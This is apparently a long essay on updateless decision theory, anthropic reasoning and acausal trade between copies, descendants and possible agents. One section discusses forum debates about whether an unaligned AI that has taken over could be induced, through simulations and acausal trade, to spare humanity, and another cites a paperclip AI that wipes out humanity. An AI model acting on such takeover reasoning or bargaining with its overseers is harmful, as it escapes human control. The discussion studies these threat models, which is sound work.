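At an exit, the driver can check whether a plan is ratifiable, given what he expects his other selves to do. The man in the bar, their common ancestor, compares whole plans, including those that no later self could carry out alone because they require every self to change at once. To recover his choice, the driver has to make the same comparison, not just find a ratifiable plan.

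### Deciding for every copy at once

Stuart Armstrong (2017) makes that comparison directly in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, which develops his anthropic decision theory through the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, Beauty goes to sleep and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, she wakes on Monday only. On tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. The question is what probability she should give to tails when she wakes. "Thirders" answer two thirds, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails. "Halfers" answer one half, because she always knew that she would wake.

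Armstrong asks what she should do instead. At each waking, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Beauty gives all her profits to one cause, and she knows that she will make the same choice at every waking. If she pays £x, the cause gains 2(1 − x) on tails and loses x on heads. Her expected contribution is

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should buy at any price below about 67p. The calculation uses only the even odds of the coin, and not the chance that today is Monday. (The price does depend on what she values. A Beauty who cared about the average profit per waking, instead of the total, would pay up to 50p.)

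A thirder who follows CDT also pays up to 67p, as does a halfer who follows EDT and counts both purchases on tails. But a thirder who counts both purchases would pay up to 80p and lose money on average, much as the driver does when he weights by arrivals and also claims control over every exit. Since a thirder and a halfer can act identically, Armstrong argues that Beauty's choices can't reveal which probability she holds, and that she doesn't need one.

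His method recovers the driver's plan in one step. Both drivers choose the same p, so each maximizes 4p − 3p² without having to work out which exit he is at. In the variant with the trap, each maximizes 1 − p + 3p² and so continues every time.

Armstrong derives the price Beauty should pay for a coupon from the principle that an agent can commit herself to a later decision, as long as her later self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. On Sunday, Beauty can work out the best price and resolve to pay it. In versions of the story without a Sunday, a machine creates one copy of Beauty on heads and two on tails, so no copy has an earlier self who could have made the commitment. For these versions, Armstrong adds the principle that agents facing identical choices with identical consequences should choose alike, however the situation came about. He imagines a Beauty who has forgotten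 everything before Monday and could pay to get her memories back while she decides. He thinks the memories would be of no use to her because they wouldn't change what the coupon is worth.

This argument is persuasive when all the copies serve one cause, but it would not persuade someone who thinks, as Ferrero does, that past decisions have their own authority. Such a person might well pay to learn whether she had already made a decision.

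Agents who are not identical also need a linking, which is Armstrong's term for any restriction on what two agents could jointly decide. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, "We will both choose the same" is self-confirming because players who believe it will both cooperate. Players who believe "We will choose differently" will both defect, so that linking is not self-confirming. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, and then maximizes expected utility using the ordinary probabilities.

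Armstrong explains why anyone would want to be such an agent by imagining a mystical brand that forces its bearer to cooperate with every other bearer. Someone who follows CDT would refuse the brand, but Armstrong writes that a common ancestor of the agents would want all of them to take every such brand they could find.

But believing in a linking doesn't guarantee a good result. Armstrong notes that followers of CDT can also be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking, in which each expects the other to choose as if their decisions were independent. Agents with a common goal can compare the available linkings and adopt the one that serves that goal best. Agents with different goals may prefer different linkings, and Armstrong's theory is incomplete because it lacks a fair way for them to divide the gains.

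## Whose preferences should the policy serve when descendants want different things?

Armstrong's copies of Beauty all give their profits to the same cause, so their preferences don't conflict. But copies can want different things even when they run the same program. *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility* (Skalse, 2018) describes two copies of an agent whose goal is to gain resources. In a shared environment, each copy tries to gain them for itself, so the two push the world towards different states. The copies therefore have different utility functions, if a utility function is defined, as Skalse defines it, as a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number.

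Robert Miles, commenting on the post, traced the difference to the word "I". An instruction to maximize the resources that I control ranks states of the world only once someone specifies who "I" is, and the ranking is different for each copy. Another commenter gave the example of two clones, Alice and Bob, who each want dollars in their own wallet. Cloning copies the wish, but each copy refers to a different wallet. Two copies of a program whose goal was to increase the total number of dollars, in anybody's wallet, would have no such conflict.

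### Before either copy knows which it is

A forum user called cousin_it replied that this could happen only to agents that aren't very smart. A very smart agent would rewrite its own goal on starting up, before it observed anything. At that moment it cannot tell which copy it is, so the resources it can expect to control are

P(copy 1) × r₁ + P(copy 2) × r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the resources that each copy ends up with. Both copies would arrive at the same sum, and each could adopt it as a permanent goal. Nobody has to give them instructions, because each starts out with the knowledge that a common ancestor would have had.

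In an invented example, two such copies find 100 units of something both want. Fighting would destroy 40 units and give the rest to the winner, and each copy is equally likely to win. Under the sum, a fight is worth 30 and any peaceful division is worth 50, so they don't fight. But the sum is the same whether they split the units 50/50 or one copy takes all 100. A copy that later learns it gets nothing may wish it had chosen a different goal.

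Skalse answered that agents of any kind have a reason to cooperate if enforcing cooperation takes fewer resources than conflict. The same argument would suggest that very intelligent agents with different utility functions are rare in general, whether or not they are copies. cousin_it considered copies a special case because they reason identically until they observe something, so their arrangement barely counts as trade. By contrast, cousin_it said, nobody can yet formalize acausal trade between agents with different source code.

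Chris van Merwijk raised three practical objections. The agent may have to observe something before it can change its code, for example because the change requires an external device. It may not know that it has copies. Its design may also not allow the change. For example, two human sociopaths who wanted to care about the average of their interests would need very different brains. cousin_it conceded the point about humans and replied that the claim was mostly about idealized updateless agents.

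An updateless agent could get around the first objection by working out later what it would have chosen at startup and acting on that. Like the heads-self in counterfactual mugging, it would then face the question of why a choice nobody made should count against what it wants now. Not knowing about the copies is harder to get around, because if an agent's prior gives no probability to being anyone else, the weighted sum contains only its own resources.

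### Goods in a branch that never happens

Suppose a common ancestor will have just one descendant, either A or B, with even odds. Whichever exists will have 100 units of material. A wants A-goods and B wants B-goods. A can turn each unit into one A-good or three B-goods, and B can turn each unit into one B-good or three A-goods.

If each descendant would serve its own preferences, the expected number of A-goods is 0.5 × 100 = 50. If each would serve the other's preferences, it is 0.5 × 300 = 150. The figures for B-goods are the same, so the exchange triples the expected number of each good, and the ancestor can approve of it without favoring either one.

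Now suppose A is the one who exists. If it keeps to the exchange, the world will contain 300 B-goods and no A-goods. The A-goods meant to compensate it are in B's branch, which did not happen. Let k be the value A places on an A-good in that branch, relative to one in its own. The outcome is worth 100 A-goods to A if both serve themselves and 300k if both keep to the exchange, so the exchange is better by A's standards only if k is more than one third. If A and B both existed in distant places, as the two envoys did, it would be enough for A to care about A-goods wherever they were. But B does not exist, so k is zero if A cares only about what is real.

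Wei Dai suggests that many people find updateless advice bizarre because they have indexical values, which depend on the position of whoever holds them, such as wanting *me* to be safe or *this* branch to go well. The utility function in Dai's theory takes in everything that happens across all the branches, but it has no way to mark which person or branch is one's own. He calls this an implicit and not entirely intentional assumption, and says it is unclear how to drop it while keeping the theory's attractive properties. People with indexical values will refuse to pay the mugger or to burn to death in the bomb case, since doing so benefits only people in other branches. Dai is unsure whether indexical values are philosophically justified, and thinks they may be irrelevant or undesirable in an AI.

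Caring only about one's own branch is different from selfishness, as DiGiovanni argued to Dai in the comments under David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). A person can be completely altruistic towards everyone who exists and still give no weight to people who don't. DiGiovanni says that he cares only about the real world. Dai finds this puzzling. If a person's earlier and later selves both care only about the one real world, the later self knows more about which world that is, so Dai doesn't see why the earlier self would ever want to overrule her. DiGiovanni answers that learning where she is changes the later self's incentives, as it does for the hitchhiker who is already safe in the city.

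Dai's puzzle does not arise in the same way for A and B, who want different things from the start. The ancestor would overrule A because A would otherwise ignore B-goods, not because A has better information. But the ancestor still needs a way to decide how much B-goods matter.

### When the ancestor has favourites

The simplest policy serves the ancestor's own preferences. Suppose the ancestor values each A-good at 0.8 and each B-good at 0.2. A can turn a unit of material into either one A-good, worth 0.8 to the ancestor, or three B-goods, worth 0.6 in total. B can turn a unit into either one B-good, worth 0.2, or three A-goods, worth 2.4 in total. The ancestor will therefore tell both descendants to make A-goods.

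| Policy | Expected A-goods | Expected B-goods | Value to this ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each serves itself | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Each serves the other | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Both make A-goods | 200 | 0 | 160 |
| Both make B-goods | 0 | 200 | 40 |

B's goals get nothing in either branch, although the ancestor gave them some weight. This happens because the ancestor's values are linear. The hundredth A-good is worth as much to it as the first, so even a modest preference for A-goods makes it put every unit toward them. It would choose the exchange if it valued A-goods at anything between 0.25 and 0.75.

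An ancestor that can bind its descendants may not mind that its favourite policy leaves B with no B-goods. If it can't bind them, B has a good reason to refuse, even if B is updateless and cares about every branch equally, because judged by the prior, B would get no B-goods by obeying and an expected 50 by ignoring the ancestor. If B ignores the policy and A follows it, both descendants serve themselves, which is worth 50 to the ancestor. An ancestor that depends on voluntary compliance should therefore write the exchange into its policy. It would get 10 less than under its favourite policy, but 100 more than if B refused.

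### Adding up what the descendants want

The ancestor could instead try to represent its descendants, by giving weight to each one's preferences and maximizing the total. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 is the best-known argument for using such a sum. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, imagines individuals with preferences of their own and an observer who judges on behalf of them all. Mongin (1994) states the result compactly. It needs two assumptions:

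- The individuals and the observer all have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, meaning that each ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function.
- If every individual is indifferent between two options, the observer is indifferent too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b.

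The observer can have any attitude to the individuals that respects the two assumptions, and the sum still follows. Mongin notes that Harsanyi repeatedly used the theorem to justify utilitarianism, alongside a separate argument in which an impartial observer chooses from behind a "veil of ignorance". The veil argument resembles cousin_it's, because in both an agent adds up interests without knowing which will be its own.

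If the ancestor is the observer and the descendants are the individuals, the theorem supports a weighted sum of the descendants' utilities but does not determine the weights. The ancestor that values A-goods at 0.8 and B-goods at 0.2 meets both assumptions, yet B gets nothing. Pareto indifference alone would even allow a zero or negative weight. Equal weights are not obviously neutral either, because a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of B's utilities by ten leaves B's preferences unchanged but makes them count ten times as much in the sum. Choosing the weights therefore requires deciding how an A-good for A compares with a B-good for B.

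The theorem also assumes that everyone ranks the same gambles using the same probabilities. This is true of A and B before the split, and both prefer the exchange if they care about all branches. After the split, A assigns probability 1 to its own branch and no longer regards the policy as a gamble. The ancestor can claim that its descendants agree on the exchange only if they still judge it by the prior, which an updateful descendant refuses to do.

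cousin_it sets each copy's weight to the probability of being that copy. With even odds, A and B make the exchange. If the prior had given A an 80 per cent chance of existing, the weights would be 0.8 and 0.2, and B would again have to make A-goods. This time B would get nothing because it was unlikely to exist.

The result also depends on whether each descendant cares about what happens in situations where it doesn't exist. If A cares about A-goods only when A exists, and B likewise, then maximising the weighted sum means each serves itself. *Geometric UDT*, a forum post about updateless machines that have to learn what people value, works through a similar contrast. The builders of a superintelligence think it equally likely that human values favour puppies or rainbows. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they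 value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The machine will be able to tell which kind of world it is in within three seconds of being switched on. The first column shows the expected values when each possible set of values applies only to its own world, and the second shows them when each set applies equally to both worlds.

| Policy | Values apply to one world | Values apply to both worlds |
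|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Give each world what its people value | 95 | 95 |
| Give each world the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, the updateless machine learns what people value and provides it. In the second, it makes rainbows everywhere, even after it has found out that the people who built it love puppies. The post calls values that reach into other worlds "nosy neighbors", and its suggested remedy is to treat the choice of policy as a bargain between the possible sets of values. The fallback, if they cannot agree, is what an updateful machine would do. The machine then picks the policy π that maximizes the product of the gains over that fallback:

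Π [Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(fallback)].

This is the bargaining solution of the mathematician John Nash. In the second column, people who value puppies and people who value rainbows have nothing to gain from trading, so each world keeps what its people value. For A and B, the exchange gives each a gain of 100 over its fallback of 50. The product of these gains is 10,000, and no other policy beats that. Making only A-goods is ruled out because B would do worse than its fallback. Multiplying B's utilities by ten would multiply every product by ten without changing which policy wins, so nobody has to decide how A-goods compare with B-goods.

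A commenter objected that the machine in the second column is right to make only rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make and, if both sets of values give equal weight to both worlds, there is no point in finding out which world this is. The reply was that this depends on what the even odds represent. If people really are half in favour of each, rainbows are the best choice. If the odds only express ignorance about what people truly value, making rainbows everywhere is an avoidable disaster for people who turn out to value puppies. The same distinction applies to the ancestor of A and B, whose 0.8 and 0.2 may express its considered tastes or its guess about what its descendants will deserve.

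Bargaining works poorly when two descendants want exactly opposite things, because no policy can benefit both. At least one of their gains is always zero or negative, so the product of all the gains cannot favour a policy that improves on the fallback for the other descendants, even if that policy leaves these two unaffected.

### Aims that belong to nobody

Nesov's proposed shared contracts offer a third possibility, since he says a contract's values need not match those of any party to it. A contract that aimed to make the smaller of the two expected amounts as large as possible would require A and B to serve each other. A could follow this contract even while considering B-goods worthless, and could also follow it only in part. If each descendant let the contract control 40 of its 100 units and kept the rest for itself, the expected amount of each good would be 90.

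Someone still has to specify the contract's aim, and a contract that aimed at 0.8 A-goods and 0.2 B-goods would treat B just as the biased ancestor did. But B can decline to take part, which limits what the contract can impose. Even judged by the prior, B has no reason to join a contract that leaves it with less than an expected 50. Many contracts give B at least that much, and some of them divide the gains much more evenly than others.

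Nesov doubts the weighted sums for a more basic reason. People usually defend maximizing expected utility on the grounds that it makes an agent's many decisions cohere. But an updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of policy, and everything it does later follows from that. Nesov therefore sees no reason why the preference behind that choice should take the form of expected utility. If he is right, an ancestor need not accept Harsanyi's first assumption. It could choose the exchange because it is fair, or because it protects the worse-off descendant, without first giving either good a value.

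An ancestor might still want to satisfy the assumption. Even if it makes only one choice, it may want that choice to be consistent with what it would have chosen from other sets of policies. Nesov himself finds coherence between actions a natural principle, and he thinks the conflict casts doubt on updatelessness as well as on expected utility. His argument removes one reason for using a weighted sum, but the ancestor may have others.

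### Humanity as the common ancestor

Humanity before advanced AI could be the common ancestor of very different branches. In some, people build a superintelligence that shares their aims and settle much of the universe. In others, an AI with different aims takes over, such as one whose only goal is to make paperclips. In principle, the two kinds of branch could help each other. People in the first kind could make some paperclips, and the AI in the second could leave Earth alone.

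In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Nate Soares argued against expecting an AI to help the people who release it. An AI that wants paperclips and follows something like FDT cooperates when that gets it more paperclips, not out of fellow feeling. If people release it without being able to tell whether it will help them in return, it gains nothing by helping them. They also can't make helping worthwhile by rewarding the AI with part of what it gives them. If it hands over half the universe and they give back 1 per cent of the universe, it ends up with 51 per cent, when it could have kept everything.

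Matolcsi accepts these arguments but thinks they miss a better offer, which people in the branches where humanity succeeds could make. They would run many convincing simulations of societies on the verge of building AI. If an AI took over in a simulation and then modified itself never to harm the humans on its Earth, the people outside would give it ten real planets. It would have to make this change before it became clever enough to find out whether it was in a simulation. An AI that refused could expect at most a server to run on.

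An AI that has just taken over in the real world would not know that it wasn't in a simulation. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated. If q is the probability that it is simulated, sparing humanity is better for a paperclip maximizer when 10q is greater than 1 − q, so q must exceed 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Although his title uses the word "bamboozle", Matolcsi says there is no trick, and that people in lucky branches would simply be giving up resources to rescue people in unlucky ones. He regards the arrangement as essentially acausal trade.

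Much of the argument that followed was about whether humanity would have enough resources to make this trade in the branches where it succeeds. Let w be the share of branches in which humanity succeeds. An AI that counts paperclips in every branch needs more than (1 − w)/w planets in return for each planet it gives up. If w is one in five, it breaks even at four planets. Soares suspected that w might be far smaller, because someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance may just be unsure whether nearly all branches succeed or nearly all fail. He calculated that if success took about 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, the survivors could not get back a single star in exchange for everything they had.

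Matolcsi and another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thought this too pessimistic for someone who works on making AI safe. Greenblatt supposed that without Soares, the chance of an AI takeover would be higher by one in ten billion. He argued that whether Soares was ever conceived depended on tiny quantum events, so if we look back 35 years, at least about one branch in ten billion should succeed. Soares largely accepted this for branches that separated decades ago, but less so for those that separated in the last few years. He added that the earlier a successful branch split off, the more lost populations its people could rescue, and the less reason they would have to choose ours.

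Even one successful branch in ten billion might be too few, because sparing people could also slow the AI down. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year. If humanity succeeds in one branch in five, compensating an AI for a year's delay would take less than a billionth of the survivors' resources. If humanity succeeds in one branch in ten billion, compensation would take twice everything the survivors could reach.

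Lucius Bushnaq objected that an AI that had taken over could run simulations too, to reassure its younger self. He thinks the number of simulations should make no difference, and that humans with a small chance p of winning can bargain for a share of roughly p. Greenblatt answered that a hundred-millionth of the expected resources would probably be enough to keep people alive. Matolcsi agreed that an ideal maximizer would not care how many simulations there were, but he wanted them anyway in case the AI that took over was less sophisticated.

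After Matolcsi proposed a bet, Soares withdrew his argument that survivors would waste resources on AIs that never really arise. He accepted that an AI should take the survivors' offers if it can't distinguish its own case from a simulated one. But he still thought it at least as plausible that aliens would trade with the AI to get humanity for their own purposes, and he expected any resulting future to be weird rather than nice.

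Of the three answers, the bargain between A and B fits the proposed trade best. Hardly anyone alive today values paperclips, so a policy that served humanity's preferences would have the AI work for humans too, and the AI would have no reason to comply. A weighted sum would need a weight for paperclips, which Harsanyi's theorem does not provide and which most people would set at zero. A bargain doesn't require humans to value paperclips. The AI wants more planets in total, and many people would give up ten spare planets in a branch where they had billions of planets if that saved one inhabited planet in another branch.

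Not everyone would accept the deal, which reopens the question of whose preferences count on the human side. Matolcsi acknowledges that giving up ten planets for one is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who values each extra planet as much as the last. He wants the deal because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. But he describes his commitment as "just my current self yelling at my future self", because he expects that in a million years, with his friends safe, he may be a total utilitarian who sees no point in honoring it.

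Dai doubted that yelling would work, because an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of the fortune that way. This did not reassure Dai. Money matters less to us the more we have, but he does not expect the same to be true of planets for future utilitarians, who can turn every extra one into something they value. Another commenter pointed out that the AI wouldn't know whether the winners would pay either, and might put the chance at one half. On the original terms, the AI should then spare humanity if it puts the probability that it is being simulated above 1/6, rather than 1/11. The offer could still work with that much doubt, but it would fail if the AI were confident that the winners would keep their planets.

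## How far back can the common ancestor be placed?

Soares and Greenblatt's argument about how many branches of humanity succeed was partly about how far back to look. Every updateless agent faces a similar choice, because its best policy depends on its prior. It could take that prior from what it knew this morning, what it knew at birth, or some state before it had any values.

How far back we place the common ancestor can change what its descendant should do. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging tosses its coin at nine in the morning. The woman reads at noon that it landed heads, and she first hears of the deal at three, when the predictor asks for her $100. If she uses her odds from two o'clock, tails has zero probability and paying is worth −$100. If she uses her odds from before noon but keeps her knowledge of the deal, paying is worth $450. If she goes back further, to before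 she could tell which predictor she would meet, she also has to consider No-mega, which rewards people who would have refused. If she should have given No-mega more than a 9/29 chance, she should refuse.

How far back the common ancestor is placed matters only when something in another branch responds to what the agent would do in this one. Placing the ancestor earlier brings in more of those branches, along with predictors and trading partners that the agent has since ruled out.

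Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to following the policy one would have wanted to commit to, but he doubts that any state of knowledge is the right one to judge policies from. A person could go back to childhood, or to before birth, imagined as a soul about to enter a random world. It is unclear whether the soul knows any logic, or what probability it would assign to a world where 2 + 2 = 5. The required state may also be one that nobody ever occupied. The woman in the example never knew about the deal without also knowing how the coin landed. Meacham starts from an agent's initial credences, but this leaves open what those credences are.

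Even when the starting point is fixed, it can be hard to tell which policy follows. Carlsmith asks what the soul should plan for Parfit's hitchhiker. It could commit to paying the driver, or to refusing the ride in order to discourage its younger self from wandering into the desert. He doesn't think this refutes such theories, but an agent that is willing to accept a certain loss has given up a simple check on bad advice, and he worries about what else it might talk itself into.

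### One compromise for every possible agent

The widest proposal puts the ancestor before anything has settled which agents will exist. It came up in a forum discussion in 2009, after Nesov remarked that possible worlds can trade with each other. Wei Dai combined this with Yudkowsky's idea that agents who know each other's source code should cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and asked whether the two together led to the following argument:

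1. Take two agents in the same world who know each other's source code. If both replace their separate preferences with one common set, they are in effect cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, so they should do it.
2. Now take an agent who has identified a counterfactual agent in another possible world, and suppose that the counterfactual agent has identified it in turn. Each should adopt common preferences, expecting the other to do the same.
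3. Repeat this for further agents, or make a single trade among all of them at once. Every sufficiently intelligent and reflective agent in every possible world ends up serving the same compromise.

Nesov agreed that this followed. He added that agents need not change their own preferences, because three cooperating agents can equally well be counted as two, by treating a pair of them as merged, or as one. The compromise should improve on whatever any smaller group could achieve by cooperating only among themselves. He thought each set of preferences would be weighted roughly by how likely agents with those preferences were to arise.

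His example was similar to Matolcsi's later trade. An AI that wants only paperclips wipes out humanity, then notices that people might have built a friendly AI instead. It sets aside some resources for human values and restores humanity from whatever information remains. Another commenter asked why the AI should look back only that far, and not to before humans evolved, when human values were one tiny possibility among a vast number.

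Nesov replied that the AI cares about counterfactual preferences only if the agents who hold them would help it in return. The distant past may contain too little information for the AI to work out what such agents would want or do, so most of the possibilities average out to nothing specific. A partner is much easier to identify if it shared the AI's history until recently. Even someone who accepts Dai's argument in principle therefore has a practical reason to prefer a recent ancestor.

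The second step of that argument is the weak one. In the first step, each agent can inspect the other's code, but a merely possible agent has no code to inspect, so its partner has to imagine both the agent and its willingness to cooperate. One commenter complained that the proposal put the two prisoners in different worlds instead of different cells, without explaining what would make them cooperate.

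Oesterheld reaches a similar conclusion about agents who actually exist elsewhere. He argues that to get the full gains from trade, they should all maximize the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. Some of the partners in Dai's version never exist, but all of Oesterheld's do, so an agent that cares about distant places can get something it wants from what its partners do there.

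### Insurance sold too late

Armstrong (2017) argues in *Acausal trade* that existing agents have no reason to honour such "pre-existence" deals. He thinks the case for them only superficially resembles the case for FDT.

An agent that follows CDT and foresees counterfactual mugging will turn itself into one that pays, because it expects to end up richer, just as it would prepare for Newcomb's problem. But if it first thinks about the mugging when the predictor tells it that it has lost the toss, it can no longer profit from paying. It was lucky not to have prepared, and Armstrong sees no reason for it to pay now.

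Armstrong then replaces the coin with arithmetic. The predictor asks for $100 because 17 × 19 = 323. The agent may briefly be unsure of the product, and it could use that moment to commit itself to paying. Armstrong thinks it clearly should do the multiplication instead. He says the same about any fact the agent can easily check or recall, such as a detail from a favourite book.

This is less clear than he suggests. If the agent gives the two answers even odds, committing itself is worth $450 in expectation at the usual stakes. Checking and then refusing is worth nothing, because the predictor foresees it. The same comparison favours preparing for a coin toss. Here, though, the agent already has everything it needs to work out the product, and it seems artificial to treat the moment before it finishes as a separate standpoint from which it can plan.

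In the next case, the agent had no earlier moment at which to make a deal. A predictor tells you there was an even chance you would have been born as someone else, with values V′ that you find stupid, instead of with your own values, V. Should you do anything to promote V′? A deal made before either person existed might have been good for both sets of values. But you have had V from the first moment you existed, and by those values promoting V′ is only a loss. People buy fire insurance before they know whether their house will burn down, but nobody can insure against never existing, because anyone who could buy the insurance already exists.

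Armstrong adds that even if ideal followers of FDT ought for some abstract reason to accept the deal, one that hadn't accepted it would never gain by changing its mind. Humans are not ideal followers of FDT, so neither they nor the agents they create need to accept it.

Meacham's objection to excusing a theory on the grounds that an agent could not bind herself does not seem to apply here. Eve herself suffers for eating every piece of the apple, whereas no existing person is worse off for the lack of a deal when someone with V ignores V′.

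The argument allows for an ancestor who really existed. In the case of A and B, who could each make the other's goods more cheaply, the ancestor existed before the split and could have bound whichever descendant came about. It would have done so for its own purposes, while the insurance was still worth buying. If it did not bind its descendants, A is in the same position as you are with V′.

Armstrong allows three exceptions. First, someone might simulate both possible people before either exists. The simulations can then benefit from making a deal, and you may have reason to keep it if you can't tell whether you are the simulation. Second, a large network of agents might support and enforce the universal compromise, and then you would comply to avoid punishment. Third, you might believe that other possible worlds are as real as this one, and care what happens in the ones where you never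 existed. Armstrong would count this as ordinary acausal trade, since he sees no philosophical difference between other worlds and parts of our own world that we cannot reach.

Nesov argued that people care about worlds they are absent from. Hardly anyone would accept a penny a day for life if everyone else would be tortured forever after she died. This is a good reply to the view that people can only value what happens while they are alive. But it gives no reason to care about a world that will never be real, because the world after a person's death will be real.

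Elsewhere in the same series, Armstrong describes acausal trade without pre-existence deals. Agents occupy separate rooms, each existing with some probability, and each can sacrifice some of its own goals to advance those of agents in other rooms. If fewer agents take part, each one gains less and so contributes less, which he calls a "double decrease". Agents may also be too unusual for others to guess at, have incompatible ideas of fairness, or be designed to refuse trade. A universal compromise would avoid some of these problems but add others, such as requiring everyone to have the same prior and to work to exclude logically impossible agents.

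### Knowing that you exist

Insurance against never existing always comes too late only if an agent can take its own existence for granted. In *SUDT*, Benja Fallenstein (2014) argues that an agent can't always do this when making decisions.

Fallenstein's argument concerns merely possible people, or "l-zombies" (logical zombies). Some program would compute an l-zombie's thoughts if anybody ran it, but nobody ever does. If somebody did, the l-zombie would think "I exist", just as you do. Ordinarily, you can ignore this, because everyone who actually has the thought is right and the people who would be wrong don't affect anything. But a predictor can make l-zombies' choices matter.

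In one of Fallenstein's examples, a predictor tosses a coin that has a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. It tells you that the coin landed heads and asks you to say "heads" or "tails". If you say "heads", it will create an AI that is good for humanity, and if you say "tails", it will destroy the world. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have predicted what you would say on being told it landed heads, and done the opposite. A policy of saying "heads" therefore saves humanity one time in a thousand, and a policy of saying "tails" saves it 999 times in a thousand.

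In another version, the predictor asks all of a million people on heads, and one of them at random on tails. Being asked therefore makes the odds of heads about 1,000 to 1. If everyone acts on those odds and says "heads", humanity still survives only one time in a thousand. On tails, the people who are not asked play no part, but the one who is asked reasons just as they would have.

In 2010, Fallenstein held a view close to Armstrong's. Suppose the toss took place a million years ago, and the predictor would have made the sky green on the other result. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever been able to profit by becoming someone who pays. Fallenstein concluded that people should refuse, but by 2014 thought they should pay. If the sky had turned green, the people who grew up under a blue one would be merely possible, but the predictor would still act on its prediction of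 what they would do. Those people would also reason that they exist and that it is too late to gain anything by paying, so you can't adopt that reasoning only when it is correct.

In an earlier, starker example from Dai, a predictor will either destroy the world now or have destroyed it a million years ago, depending on what you choose. Dai chose destruction now, so that humanity would at least have had its history. If you are certain that you exist, you might instead choose destruction in the past, because it evidently didn't happen.

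These examples extend Armstrong's simulation exception to predictors that don't simulate anyone. He once argued that it should make no difference whether a predictor simulates an agent or predicts it some other way, but he now thinks that was wrong. Some of Fallenstein's readers doubted that a predictor could predict an agent without simulating it, since working out everything a program would do looks much like running it. Others pointed out that a prediction can take much less work than that. Someone who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can guess what it will do with 10,000 without running it. A predictor who has read enough of your letters might guess your answer in the same way, and then nobody experiences being you in the other branch.

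A defender of FDT suggested to Schwarz that someone facing blackmail might be merely hypothetical, depending on whether they pay. Schwarz reasonably replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could change that. Fallenstein also accepts that people should believe they exist, so the dispute is about whether they may use that belief when choosing a policy that would also have determined what happened if they didn't exist.

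For the deal between V and V′ to work, the person with V′ would have had to work out what you would do. Even if that person could, you might not care about the result. A commenter on *SUDT* imagined someone who values a good future only in worlds he inhabits and therefore says "heads". Fallenstein agreed that such a person should say "heads", but on reflection would still care what happened to the real world even as a merely possible person.

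Fallenstein also thinks that ignoring worlds where one doesn't exist leads to absurd choices. Suppose you wake in the year 2100 holding a button that costs $1 to press. Humanity had an even chance of surviving. A reliable predictor gave you the button only if humanity survived and it expected you to press, or if humanity died out and it expected you not to. Otherwise, it woke you without one. If you count only the worlds in which someone in your exact position exists, pressing looks like the right choice, because humanity survived in almost every world where the button is pressed. But humanity's chances were even whatever you do, so pressing only changes the circumstances in which you get a button, and costs you a dollar.

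### A father who faced the same choice

Schwarz gives an example in which reasoning from before one's own existence seems to make a person's life worse. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make him miserable, but he also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man might well never have existed, and he would much rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have a child.

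Suppose, with invented numbers, that never existing is worth 0 to him, a miserable life 60 and a happy one 100. Let q be the probability that his father's choice depended on FDT's recommendation. If FDT recommends having a child, the man exists and gets 60. If it recommends against, he exists only if his father chose on some other basis, so he gets 100(1 − q) on average. Having a child is therefore better under FDT if q is above 40 per cent. A man who follows CDT treats his existence as settled, compares 100 with 60, and chooses not to have a child.

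A commenter argued that the story was incoherent. The father would have been miserable too, so he must have had a child only because his own father had faced the same choice, and so on back. Eventually, the line reaches a man whose existence did not depend on the choice. He would have had no children, so none of his descendants would exist to face it. Schwarz answered that the man only thinks it likely, not certain, that his father followed FDT in the same situation, and that this is possible even if the line began differently.

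Schwarz also sees no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here. The comparison depends largely on what one counts. If everyone in a family follows CDT, the family ends with the first member who faces this choice, while a family of FDT followers continues but everyone in it is miserable. A childless man who follows CDT can enjoy his life only because his father chose differently, but that is no reason for him to be miserable unless he thinks he owes something to the policy that produced him.

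The father is an ancestor in the everyday sense, but he doesn't play the sender's role. The sender chose one policy for both of her envoys, while the father chose only for himself, using a procedure he already had. That makes him more like the other player in a twin prisoner's dilemma. The father and son also don't exchange anything, since the father's choice gave the son his life but the son's choice does nothing for the father.

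If the father and son have a common ancestor in the relevant sense, it is whoever gave them the procedure, perhaps a grandparent or a teacher. That person would have taught both men to have children if the aim was for the family to continue, but not to have them if the aim was only for its living members to be happy. Schwarz's story includes no such person. The son can rely only on the fact that his father probably reasoned as he does, and CDT gives that fact no weight.

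### Trading places with a neighbour

People may already cooperate with counterfactual selves in situations much closer to their actual one. *Counterfactual trade* (owencb, 2015) considers two people, A and B, and an easily imagined situation in which their positions are reversed. A helps B now, and the counterfactual B would help the counterfactual A. This is a trade between the real A and the counterfactual B, provided that each cares about the other version of themselves.

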